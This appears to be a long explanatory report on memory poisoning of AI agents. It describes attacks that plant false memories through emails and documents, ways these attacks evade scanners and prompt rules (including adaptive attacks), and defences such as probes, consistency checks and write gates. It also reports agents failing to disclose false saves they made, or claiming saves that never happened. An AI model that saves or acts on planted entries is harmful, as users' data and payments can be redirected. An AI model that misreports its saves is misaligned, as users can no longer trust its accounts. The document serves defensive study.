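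The benefit therefore depends on what the user does with the replies, which revealed all but one of the 27 attacks that took effect. A user who read every reply and removed every entry it revealed would have been left with one attack, but ignoring the replies would have left all 27 in place. If the user acted on half of the disclosures (an invented figure), about 14 would remain, or 25% of the 56 cases.

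Asking also seems to have made some agents save less. The number of saved entries fell from 53 to 38 on OpenClaw and from 29 to 19 on the agent running Sonnet 4.6, while Sonnet 4.5 saved about as many as before. A model that has to account for its actions may consider them more carefully, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the fewest false entries but reported the smallest share of those it saved. It left 13 of its 19 saves unreported, although the user had asked for a report, and all 13 later took effect. The sample is small, but a model's resistance to saving false entries may be a poor guide to whether it will report those it saves.

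The agent's answer may also be wrong, because a model writes it after reading the attacker's email, which can influence the answer as well as the save. Even without an attacker, weaker models may confirm saves they never made. If the answer and the stored entries disagree, the user should trust the stored entries. Zhang and colleagues trained MemGhost on ordinary requests to check and summarise email, so an attacker who also trained it against this question might do better.

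Asking the agent works only when a user is present. In background runs of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, none of the 56 attacks was visible to the user. A user could add a reporting instruction to the scheduled task, but the experiment covered only foreground requests. OpenClaw also keeps these instructions in a file that the agent can edit, so a successful attack might remove the reporting instruction. Asking the next morning is a weaker check because the new session may not contain the email or the record of the tool call. The agent may then have only its notes, including the false one.

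### Whether a user would notice a false entry

Zhang and colleagues assume that users don't routinely inspect stored memory. They reason that the chat window doesn't show it, some databases aren't designed for people to read, and the volume grows over weeks of use. These reasons are plausible, but the team did not measure how often users look or what they notice. The 1.8% result therefore doesn't establish the success rate against typical users, who might never ask the question or act on the answer.

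Some agents can display their tool activity, which would include memory writes, but users normally have to turn this option on. Even then, a user could easily miss a memory write among the hundreds of routine file operations a constantly running agent performs. A notice that appears only when memory changes, like Gemini's, would be easier to follow.

Seeing a stored entry helps only if the user can tell that it is false. Any user would recognise the false age of 102 that Rehberger planted in Gemini, but MemGhost's training rewarded entries that matched the format and tone of legitimate ones. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a stored preference for one brand of drink. A user who has bought that brand before might assume the agent had noticed the habit.

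Users are better at judging memory entries about themselves than entries that hold a server address, a supplier's bank details or a record of how the agent completed a task last month. To check those, they need a source outside the agent, such as a signed contract or a colleague who runs the system. Attacks that combine several harmless-looking entries are even harder to spot.

A sensible review starts with entries that could cause harm if false, such as those that name a recipient, account or web address, tell the agent to trust a particular source, or require it to do something every time. This would catch many attempts to redirect data or money, as well as the promotional prompts that Microsoft found. It would be less likely to catch a false fact that gives no instruction, such as an invented illness.

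### How much can happen before the next review

Even a user who recognises every false entry may find one too late. In an invented example, a user reviews memory once a week and has two conversations a day on a particular topic. If the agent saves a false entry on that topic midway between two reviews, seven of those conversations take place before the next review.

The chance that the entry affects a given conversation comes from the sleeper study by Pulipaka and colleagues. For related conversations, the calculation takes a recall rate of 94%, within the range for a manager model, and GPT-5.4's use rate of 42%. Multiplying the two gives 0.94 × 0.42, or about 39%. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one effect before the review is:

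1 − (1 − 0.39)⁷ ≈ 0.97

In about 97% of such cases, the weekly review would therefore come after the attack had already influenced a conversation. The study counted any detectable influence, so this figure is not the chance of serious harm.

Independence is the weakest assumption. At the extreme, if all seven conversations had the same outcome, the chance of at least one effect would be 39%, so the true figure probably lies between 39% and 97%.

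More frequent reviews help. If the user reviews the store daily and an entry is saved midway between two reviews, only one related conversation takes place before the user looks, so the chance falls to 39%. But reading the whole store every day is a lot of work, and the user still has to recognise the entry. If the user has a 50% chance of recognising it at each weekly review (another invented figure), it stays in the store for an average of one extra week, which adds 14 related conversations.

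Reviews are even less useful against entries meant to influence an agent's actions. GPT-5.4 acted on 83% of these entries in related tasks, and the manager model recalled at least 94% of them, so a single related task has about a 78% chance of triggering the action. If that task is a payment, a review the next day can't prevent the loss.

### What a user cannot enforce

A user can tell an agent never to save anything from an email. The instruction may help, but it cannot block a write to memory if the model follows the attacker's text instead. An approval step is stronger if the memory software holds each entry until the user confirms it outside the conversation. A request for approval in the chat is weaker, because the attacker may have caused the agent to make it.

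Users also can't choose what information the store keeps about each entry. If the software didn't record that a preference came from a stranger's email, users can't tell by reading the list. They can delete the preference, but can only find other entries from the same email by searching for similar wording. The platform could record the source when it saves each entry, then use that record to undo every change from the same source. No user setting can replace this control.

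Users who run an open-source agent and can change its code are the exception. They can restrict which processes write to the memory files, or make the files read-only while the agent handles untrusted material. Users of a hosted assistant depend on the controls the company provides, which can change. If they rely on a project or a memory switch to contain untrusted material, they have to check after each major update that it still works the same way.

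## Detecting poisoned content and poisoned entries

A person who reviews an agent's memory sees only the finished entries, often days after the agent saved them. Software can check earlier and more often: before the agent reads a document, while the model processes it, when the agent proposes an entry, when it recalls one, and after the run ends. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), most defences so far act at recall, when the false entry is already in the store.

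| Detector | What it reads | How it decides | What it produces | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document scanner | An email, page or file before the agent reads it | Searches for text that tries to instruct the model | An alarm, or a copy without the suspicious text | Platform or deployer; a user can do it by hand |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity as it reads | Compares the activity with known clean and poisoned examples | A suspicion score | Whoever runs the model |
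| Entry check | A proposed entry and the existing ones | Tests for contradiction or novelty, or asks a model to judge | A decision to save, reject or rewrite | Platform |
| Comparison at recall | The entries recalled for one request | Finds entries that lead to a different conclusion from the rest | A smaller set of entries | Platform |
| Run auditor | The record of messages, tool calls and results | Asks a model whether the run was safe | A verdict on the run | Platform, or a deployer with the logs |

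Someone who installs an open-source agent and can change its code can add most of these. They can add probes only if they also run the model on their own hardware.

### Scanning documents before the agent reads them

Dash and colleagues ran four existing prompt-injection detectors on attacks from MPBench, their memory-poisoning benchmark. PIGuard is a small classifier that labels a text as an attack or harmless. CommandSans marks the words in a document that look like instructions to an AI, so that software can delete them. DataFilter uses a model to rewrite the document without the injected instructions. PromptArmor prompts a general-purpose model to find the injected instructions. Its model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, was by far the largest of the four.

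The researchers also retrained PIGuard and CommandSans on memory-poisoning examples and adapted PromptArmor to the task. False positives are alarms on harmless items.

| Detector | All attacks caught | Strong-signal caught | Weak-signal caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
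| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |

Every version of every detector missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks, which read like ordinary information. Dash and colleagues consider this a structural limit. For example, a false login address in a network guide contains no suspicious command, and nothing in the document shows that the address is wrong. A better model than Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, could help somewhat, but it would need information from outside the document to identify the correct address.

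Retraining had mixed results. PIGuard caught far more weak-signal attacks but also raised 16 times as many false alarms. CommandSans improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms, and PromptArmor got slightly worse. DataFilter flagged harmless items more than twice as often as attacks. Some of the harmless items contained information that the agent was supposed to save, and a filter of this kind may mistake that information for an injected instruction.

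### How many alarms are real

The value of an alarm also depends on how common poisoned items are. Suppose that one item in 1,000 is poisoned (an invented figure, since nobody has measured the real one) and that PromptArmor scans 100,000 items. It catches about 68 of the 100 poisoned items and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 68 of its 1,067 alarms are real, or about 6%. As a formula:

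P(poisoned | alarm) = (0.6767 × 0.001) / (0.6767 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.06

The share of alarms that are real rises to about 41% if one item in 100 is poisoned, and falls below 1% if one in 10,000 is.

The 6% figure is imprecise. The published percentages fit a test with 300 attacks and 300 harmless items, in which case the 1.00% false-positive rate comes from three false alarms. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the share of alarms that are real could be anywhere from 25% down to 2%.

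Retraining helped PIGuard catch more attacks but made a larger share of its alarms false. By the same calculation, if one item in 1,000 were poisoned, about 10% of its alarms would have been correct before retraining and less than 1% afterwards.

Whether a 6% rate is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A person who investigates every alarm would look at about 16 items for each real attack, and would probably soon start ignoring the alarms. If an alarm only stops the agent from saving anything from that item, each false alarm means one missed note. Either way, the 32 poisoned items that raise no alarm still reach the agent.

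### Scanners against MemGhost and the sleeper attack

DataSentinel, another prompt-injection detector, gives a separate model a secret code and tells it to repeat the code and ignore the text that follows, which is the document under test. If the model's reply lacks the code, something in the document has probably overridden the instruction, and DataSentinel flags the document.

Zhang and colleagues report that DataSentinel missed 91.59% of the emails from MemGhost, their attack that plants a false memory with a single message. DataSentinel flags a text if it stops a separate model from repeating a code. It probably missed these emails because a text can persuade an agent to save a fact without interfering with that test.

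That percentage equals 98 of 107. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the agent saved the false memory in 107 of 112 attempts across foreground and background runs, so the detector was probably tested only on successful attacks. Including the five failed attempts would make little difference to the result.

The sleeper study by Pulipaka and colleagues reports more favourable results. Their scanner is a model that reads each document before the assistant does and tries to find and remove the attacker's passage. The best version, which used the open-weight model Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating the passage. That score measures how well the scanner finds an attack, so it cannot replace the false-positive rate in the calculation above.

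The attack was also easier to recognise than MemGhost because its one reusable text is an instruction pattern designed to trigger a save. It therefore resembles the strong-signal attacks that PromptArmor mostly caught.

The study's main results don't show whether the scanner would hold up against an adaptive attack, because they include such attacks only for defences that add warnings to the assistant's prompt. Adapting the attack sometimes made a large difference against those defences. With one automatically optimised warning, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of the false entries about behaviour from the original attack, but 64.6% from the adapted one. The scanner's high score on the original attack is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows which scanner the agent uses. Such an attacker could also aim instructions at the scanner, since it is a language model reading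 the same hostile text.

### Probing the model's internal activity

An activation probe detects poisoned content from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token the model reads. Pulipaka and colleagues averaged these lists over each document and trained a small classifier to distinguish clean documents from those containing the attack. The best single-layer probes had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As few as 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95.

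A probe's AUROC alone does not determine how many attacks it would catch at an acceptable false-positive rate. As a rough guide, if the scores of clean and poisoned documents each follow a bell curve of the same width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 50% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with 0.99 would catch about 83%. PromptArmor's 67.67% falls within that range, though the two tests used different attacks.

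The separation was clearest in the middle and later layers, which Pulipaka and colleagues take as a sign that the probes detect how the model processes the request to save rather than surface features of the text. If so, rewording the text might not be enough to evade them. But the main results don't include an adaptive attack on the probes. An attacker who can download an open-weight model could train a copy of the probe and test wordings against it.

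The researchers also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input when it computes the next token. Successful attack texts received more attention than failed ones in every vulnerable model. On the paper's scale, the average in Gemma-4-26B was 0.8 for successful texts and 0.5 for failed ones. In Qwen-3.6-35B, the averages were 1.4 and 0.8. Attention alone would be a poor way to detect poisoning, however, because GPT-OSS-20B also gave the attack text noticeable attention but saved none of the false entries in a small test.

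A probe trained on one model doesn't transfer directly to another. When the researchers matched models by the directions in which their activations varied most, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54, or about chance. Rotating one model's activations to line up with the other's raised it to between 0.74 and 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for probes trained directly on the target model in the same test. A platform would therefore have to realign or retrain its probes whenever it changed models.

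Access is the larger obstacle. Users and most developers cannot see the activations of ChatGPT or Claude, so only the companies that run those models could add a probe. An organisation that runs an open-weight model itself could add one without permission.

### Checking a proposed entry against existing ones

Once the agent has decided what to save, software can compare the proposed entry with what the store already holds. The MemPoison benchmark of Gao and colleagues includes a consistency check that does this with a simple formula. For a proposed entry x and a trusted entry m already in the store, the risk is:

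risk(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u)

Here a measures how much the words in the two entries overlap, s indicates whether they give different addresses, such as web domains or email accounts, and u indicates whether the proposed entry contains words of change, such as "replace" or "switch". The software calculates the risk against each trusted entry and rejects the proposed entry if the highest result exceeds 0.58.

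In an invented example, a trusted entry gives the address of a company's server, and an attacker proposes an entry with the false claim that the server has moved to another address. With a = 0.6, s = 1 and u = 1, the risk is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, and the software rejects the entry. If the attacker instead splits the claim into several harmless-looking entries, one of them might give the address of "the newer server". That entry shares fewer words with the trusted one and contains no word of change. With a = 0.4, s = 1 and u = 0, its risk is 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.53, and the software saves it. A genuine notice that the server had moved would also score 0.82 and be rejected.

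Gao and colleagues tested this check and others with the same models and memory stores they had used in their test without defences. The attack columns show the corruption rate (how often the attack changed the response as intended), and the last column shows how often the agent answered correctly without an attack.

| Defence | All attacks | Single entries | Combined entries | Dormant entries | Correct without attack |
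|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 94.40% |
| Perplexity filter | 58.64% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% | 61.28% |
| Recall weighted by source | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 93.98% |
| Novelty filter | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% | 94.02% |
| PromptGuard | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% | 93.27% |
| Memory sanitisation | 27.27% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 92.98% |
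| Consistency check | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 93.71% |
| Model as judge | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 93.81% |
| Consistency, novelty and source weighting together | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 93.77% |

The perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. It hardly reduced corruption and severely disrupted the agent's ordinary work, because genuine entries full of server names and program code look more improbable than fluent false ones. The novelty filter rejects entries with many words or addresses that the store doesn't yet contain. PromptGuard is a classifier for injected instructions, used here on proposed entries. Memory sanitisation cleans an entry before deciding whether to keep it. The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that received the proposed entry, its source and a summary of the store.

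Gao and colleagues describe combined and dormant entries as harder to stop, and the results for the consistency check fit that pattern. It cut corruption by 89% for single entries, 56% for combined entries and 64% for dormant ones. The judge fits the pattern only for combined entries, where it cut corruption by 57%, compared with about 73% for single entries and 75% for dormant ones. More corruption remained with the judge for dormant entries than for single ones because dormant attacks succeed more often without a defence. A judge can flag a dormant instruction such as "copy the month-end report to an outside address" at any time, but each part of a combined attack is harmless by itself.

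The team also found that, averaged over the checks on writing, 40.19% of the single-entry attacks were stopped before anything was saved, while 25.79% reached the store and caused the harmful response. For dormant entries, 47.16% still caused the harmful response.

### What entry checks cost in lost memories

The last column of the table omits an important drawback of these checks, although it suggests that most of them have almost none. The consistency and novelty checks admit the first genuine entries unexamined, because they need something to compare later entries with. In a run without an attack, they therefore had little or nothing to reject.

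Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds to keep 85% of genuine entries in a calibration sample, and so to reject about 15%. If one entry in 1,000 were poisoned, fewer than 1% of rejections would be correct, even if the check caught every attack. The agent would also forget about one in seven things its user wanted it to remember, which would be irritating.

In a separate test, a control that rejected every new entry reduced the corruption rate to 3.70%, lower than any defence in the table. But the agent correctly completed only 2.20% of the tasks that depended on a genuine update. A low corruption rate therefore means little unless the same test also measures how well the agent takes in new information.

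The choice of model also matters. Pulipaka and colleagues replayed the same conversations through five small models acting as memory managers. The managers were choosing what to remember, not trying to detect attacks, but their choices also kept out some false entries. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 24.3% of the false entries, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite saved 63.8%. The cautious managers often saved nothing in borderline cases, so they would probably miss some genuine preferences too.

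A faster option is Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. It screens every read and write between the agent and its store. Zorz reports in *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* that the tool catches 92.5% of attacks and takes 59 microseconds per check. A large language model could not run that fast, so the tool presumably relies on patterns and simple rules, which weak-signal attacks are designed to avoid. The 92.5% figure also does not measure how often the tool flags genuine entries.

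Dash and colleagues suggest judging entries by what the agent is allowed to do instead of by how attacks usually look. The monitor would use a list of what the agent may store, which actions it may take and which outside addresses it may contact. A false login address would raise an alarm because it isn't on the list, however natural the sentence around it. They have not tested the idea, and someone would have to write and maintain the list, which is more realistic for a company's agent than for a personal assistant. The approach also offers little protection against a false preference or an invented illness.

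Some poisoned entries contain nothing that a content check can detect. When an agent summarises a poisoned document, it stores a genuine summary in the model's own words. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that such an entry looks the same as a summary of a clean document unless the system has recorded where the content came from.

### Comparing the entries recalled for a request

A memory entry that looks harmless when saved may stand out when a request makes it relevant. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence on this idea and illustrates it with an email agent. An entry telling the agent to prioritise urgent-looking emails seems reasonable until a phishing message arrives. If the agent's other memories of handling email lead it to distrust the message, the entry that gives the message priority becomes an outlier.

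A-MemGuard sits between recall and action, and works as follows:

1. The software recalls several entries related to the request.
2. For each entry separately, the model explains how it would handle the request using that entry.
3. The software reduces each explanation to a chain of things and the relations between them, so that it can compare the chains.
4. It scores how far each chain departs from the others, and drops the entries whose score exceeds a threshold.
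5. It stores the rejected chains as "lessons" in a separate memory.
6. Before the agent acts, the software compares the agent's plan with these lessons. If it finds a similar one, the agent has to reconsider.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success rates by more than 95%, and by over 97% on an agent that works with hospital records. The reduction was smaller, at more than 60%, when the attacker could influence memory only by talking to the agent. That figure is more relevant to most of the attacks described so far, in which the attacker has no direct access to the memory store.

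The method assumes that most of the memory is genuine. This is usually true of the whole store, but the method compares only the entries recalled for one request. For example, if an attacker planted four consistent entries about a supplier in a store of 1,000, they would make up only 0.4% of the store. But if the software recalled five entries for a question about that supplier, the attacker's four could form the majority, making the one genuine entry the outlier.

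*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA that exploits this assumption by flooding the store with consistent false entries. According to the paper, A-MemGuard works against attacks with few entries but fails against FARMA. The researchers have an interest in this result because they propose a rival defence, but the failure follows directly from A-MemGuard's assumption. The same failure could occur without a flood if an agent repeatedly follows a false record and saves each run as another success.

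A consensus check also needs at least two entries to compare. The benchmark *MemForm* (2026) includes an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check when the software recalls only one entry or can't read the format of the model's explanation. If an attacker invented bank details for a new supplier, the memory would often contain no competing entry.

When a user moves house or a company changes its procedure, the first entry to record the change will disagree with all the older ones, so A-MemGuard could reject it even though it is correct. The correct behaviour would then enter the lesson memory as a mistake to avoid. A-MemGuard also adds considerable work, because the model has to produce and condense an explanation for every recalled entry before it begins its answer.

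A simpler design gives all the recalled entries to one auditor model, which returns only those it classifies as safe. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in this role as a baseline for its own defence. Results in *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, suggest that model judges can be erratic when they examine entries one at a time. Llama 3.1 70B caught 31% of the poisoned entries, and the much smaller Mistral-7B caught none.

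MemShield first checks how the recalled entries were saved. It raises an alarm if they came from the same few writers, arrived in a short burst or were saved in similar circumstances, and it sends only unclear cases to a judge model. The first check caught at least 93% of the attacks with both models tested. The full system raised the median detection rate from 30% to 100% while making 67.8% fewer calls to the judge.

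MemShield could usefully supplement A-MemGuard, because enough false entries to outvote the genuine ones may also leave a suspicious pattern of writers and times. But it is designed for coordinated attacks, in which someone controls several accounts, a data feed or an internal program. A single email that plants one entry would not leave such a pattern. The method also needs reliable records of who wrote each entry and when, which only the platform can keep.

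Deshmukh and Das also give a guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate of the judge:

α + 1/(N + 1) ≈ 0.082

The value α is the error rate the operator chooses, and N is the number of clean examples used to set the threshold. Few of these defences offer such a guarantee, but it holds only if later clean entries resemble those examples. The limit also allows many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one set of recalled entries in 1,000 were poisoned and the false-positive rate were at the limit, only about 1% of alarms would be real, even if the defence caught every poisoned set.

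### Removing entries to find the cause

Another way to examine a recalled entry is to remove it and run the request again, as the influence measures in Gao and colleagues' benchmark do. For single-entry attacks, removing the poisoned entry lowered the response's average match with the attacker's target from 0.532 to 0.266, a difference of 0.266 that is the entry's influence.

Removing one entry at a time can mislead, however. If the attacker has planted the same claim twice, removing one copy changes nothing, because the other still works. Both then appear innocent, with influences of 0, although removing the two together changes the response completely. Ω, the benchmark's measure of how far two entries depend on each other, is 1 when an attack needs both. Here it is:

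Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1

The value of −1 means that either entry is sufficient. An investigator who tested entries only one at a time would miss the duplicates.

Testing k recalled entries singly and in pairs takes 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 runs, including the original, so three entries need seven runs and 15 need 121. Testing groups larger than pairs would take still more.

Influence also doesn't prove that an entry is false. Removing the user's real food allergy from memory would change a restaurant recommendation, as it should. The researchers could tell harmful from useful influence because they knew the attacker's target, which a defender normally doesn't. The method is therefore better suited to tracing the cause of a known bad action than to raising alarms. A platform could automate it, and a user could do a crude version by temporarily removing a suspicious entry and asking the same question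 in a new session.

### Auditing the whole run

A run auditor has the most information about a session because it reads what the agent was told and everything it did. AgentDoG is a model trained to judge agent runs and explain what made them unsafe. Zhang and colleagues report that it missed 93.46% of the MemGhost attacks on OpenClaw and 40.38% of those on the agent they built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit.

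The gap between the two agents is large, but they differed in both model and surrounding software, so the figures don't show which difference made the attacks easier to detect. Even in the better result, two attacks in five went undetected.

One likely reason for the misses is that little in the run is unusual. Personal agents routinely open emails, update their notes and write short summaries. To catch the poisoning, the auditor would have to know that the email's claim was false or that the sender had no authority to change the user's preferences.

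The delay between saving an entry and the harm it causes makes detection even harder. In the first session, the auditor sees a routine note and no damage. In a later session, it may see a payment that follows a stored preference, but the attacker's email is no longer in the record. The auditor can connect the payment to the email only if the platform recorded the preference's source when the agent saved it.

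## Platform controls on what may be saved

A platform can restrict what an agent saves whether or not a detector recognises an attack. Some restrictions are instructions to the model, and work only if the model follows them while reading the attacker's text. Others are built into the software that receives the save request, so they still apply after an attacker has manipulated the model.

### Rules and warnings in the prompt

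The cheapest control is an extra instruction in the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions against their sleeper attack:

- **Simple rules.** A short block at the end of the system prompt tells the model to treat instructions in outside content as untrusted data, and to update memory from such content only if the user confirms it.
- **Optimised rules.** An automated search wrote a longer block. It tried each draft on attacks and on genuine save requests, and a second model read the failures and revised the text.
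- **Marking.** The software places the document between markers that label it untrusted, and adds a reminder after it not to save anything on the document's word alone.
- **Simple rules and marking together.**

The researchers then repeated their search for attack text with access to the defended prompts to produce an adaptive attack. The table shows write rates for false entries about the assistant's behaviour when the model itself writes to memory. In each defended cell, the first figure is for the original attack and the second is for the adaptive one. "None" means the model saved no false entries under either attack.

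| Model | No defence | Simple rules | Optimised rules | Marking | Simple rules and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | none | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | none | none | none | 0.0% / 0.2% |
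| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The same few lines of simple rules in the prompt took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.6% to zero but left GPT-5.4 at 96.8%. A platform therefore has to retest a prompt whenever it changes models, because results on one model are a poor guide to how the prompt will work on another.

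The optimised rules brought all six models to 6.2% or less against the original attack, but the adaptive attack raised Kimi K2.6 to 64.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 25.2%. For entries aimed at an agent's actions, Kimi's figure rose from 2.5% to 37.5%. The adaptive text did worse than the original in some cells, but an attacker can use whichever works better, so the higher figure in each cell is the one to plan for.

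These rules had already failed once during development. The first optimised version handled about 22 of 24 test cases correctly against an early form of the attack. On a new set of 24 cases with the stronger attack used in the main test, it handled six correctly. Further searching raised the score to 24 of 24, which lasted until the researchers adapted the attack again.

Marking can also be much less effective when the attack text is in the body of the document, which the table doesn't show because the main test put the text at the end. When Pulipaka and colleagues moved the adaptive text into the body, Kimi K2.6 saved between 53% and 61% of the false entries about behaviour despite the markers, compared with 3% when the text came at the end. GPT-5.5 saved at most 8% in any position.

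The researchers also checked whether the two sets of rules stopped the assistant from saving what users wanted. Each model received 70 direct requests to remember something, and every model saved something for at least 69 of them. This is reassuring, but the test included only explicit requests. The optimised rules allow a save only when the user's own typed message explicitly asks for one, so an agent that follows them should no longer save a preference that the user merely mentions. The test could not measure that loss.

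A rule based on what the user typed also depends on the software to identify that text. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found put a company's instruction into the user's message, so the optimised rules would treat it as a legitimate request.

### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

A model maker can instead train a model, such as Meta-SecAlign, to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in outside content. Zhang and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign against their MemGhost emails, which still planted 49.07% of the false memories. In 98.15% of cases, the visible reply showed no sign of the attack.

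Those percentages correspond to 53 and 106 of the benchmark's 108 cases, so the test probably included the 52 cases used to train the attacker model. The rate on unseen cases could be lower. Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the same model without its protective training, so the result shows that the training is insufficient but not how much it helped.

One reason for the failure may be that such training targets instructions, and an email that only states a false fact contains no instruction for the model to ignore. Zhang and colleagues found that their attacker model had learned to phrase a claim as authoritative, reusable knowledge instead of as something a particular email said.

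### The same model in different software

The clearest evidence that the surrounding software matters comes from the sleeper study, which swapped imitation ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini set-ups between models. A set-up consists of the system prompt, the memory tool, the place where existing memories appear and the format in which the model receives a document. The study used the same 100 attacks throughout, half aimed at behaviour and half at actions, with no added defence.

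| Model | GPT-style set-up | Claude-style set-up | Gemini-style set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 saved 97 of the 100 false entries in one set-up and 1 in another. In their own set-ups, the three models saved between 36% and 97%, a smaller difference than changing the software made to GPT-5.5 alone. The platform writes all the text and code that changed in this experiment, so it can lower its write rate without waiting for a more resistant model. It can also undo a resistant model's advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6% of the entries aimed at actions in its own set-up and 56% in the GPT-style one.

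The researchers changed the whole set-up at once, so the experiment can't show which part was responsible. The document format is a plausible cause. In the imitations, the Claude-style set-up puts a document inside labelled tags and the Gemini-style one puts it in a structured record, while the GPT-style one inserts it as plain text directly before the user's question. Attack text at the end of a plain-text document can easily look like the start of the user's message.

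The model may have saved fewer false entries partly because it was less willing or able to use an unfamiliar memory tool, in which case it would save fewer genuine entries too. The swap experiment measured only false entries. A platform that repeated it on its own product would need to count both kinds and change one component at a time.

### Limiting what the software accepts

Dash and colleagues recommend precise policies on what an agent may store, partly because OpenClaw, the more conservative of their two agents, had about half the write rate of Hermes. Such a policy is much stronger when software enforces it. A system prompt can tell the model to save only display preferences, but the model may still save something else. If the memory software offers only two fields, preferred language and date format, each with a fixed set of values, an attacker can at worst set the wrong language.

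Fixed fields suit an agent with a narrow job, but a personal assistant needs to remember things nobody listed in advance. That requires a free-text field, where an attacker can put a false claim. The platform then needs a write gate, a software check that must approve each entry before it reaches the store. The agents that Dash and colleagues studied had no such check.

A gate can run the content checks that look for suspicious entries, but its more dependable rules concern where the content came from and what sort of entry it is. An invented policy for an office assistant might look like this:

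| Source of the content | Preference of the user | Contact, account or web address | Standing instruction or procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by the user | Save | Save | Ask the user |
| Colleague with a verified identity | Ask the user | Ask the user | Refuse |
| Anyone else | Refuse | Ask the user | Refuse |

The bottom row treats preferences more strictly than addresses because strangers have no legitimate reason to state the user's preferences, while suppliers normally provide their own addresses. Polite or natural wording doesn't help an attacker get past a rule based on the source of an entry. It could still help an attacker pass off an instruction as a fact, since a model would probably have to decide which of the two a sentence is. When that decision is uncertain, the gate should apply the stricter rule.

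The gate protects the store only if every write passes through it. Agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes write to memory through the memory tool, but also before compaction, in background reviews and when a scheduled process promotes old notes. If the memory is stored in ordinary text files, the agent can also change it with its general file-editing tool. The platform has to block that tool from the memory files, or an attacker can bypass the gate by asking the agent to edit them directly.

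### Keeping outside content away from the memory tool

The platform can also have a model read outside content, such as an email, in a separate session that has no memory tool. That model returns a result to the main agent, which can write to memory but never sees the original text.

The sleeper study tested something close to this in its experiments with manager-written memory. The manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so a false claim could reach the store only through the reply. Against the older fake-review attack, this separation cut the write rate for false entries about behaviour from 79.0% to 5.4% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 62.8% to 2.0% with Kimi K2.6. But the optimised attack text still succeeded in most attempts with both models, because it could influence the reply.

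The separation therefore requires the software to restrict what the reading model may return. If the main agent needs to know when a meeting starts, the software can accept a date and time and discard everything else. A free-form summary cannot be restricted this way, so the software should still treat it as outside content.

A simpler version uses one agent and removes its memory tool for as long as outside content is in the context window. Rehberger's attack on Gemini delayed the save until the user's next message. Keeping the tool unavailable for the rest of the conversation would have prevented the user's "yes" from triggering that save. The drawback is that after opening an email, the user would have to start a new conversation or use the memory settings to save anything to memory.

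Compaction needs the same separation. Dash and colleagues recommend filters that distinguish trusted from untrusted sources during summarisation, but did not test any. One design would summarise the user's messages and the outside content in separate model calls. The agent could use both summaries to finish the current task, but only the summary of the user's messages could go into persistent memory. Repeating a claim across several documents would then make it prominent only in the summary of outside content, which the software doesn't keep.

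This would work less well when the important information is in the outside content, as in a long research task. The software could keep a summary of that content too, if it marks the summary as outside content.

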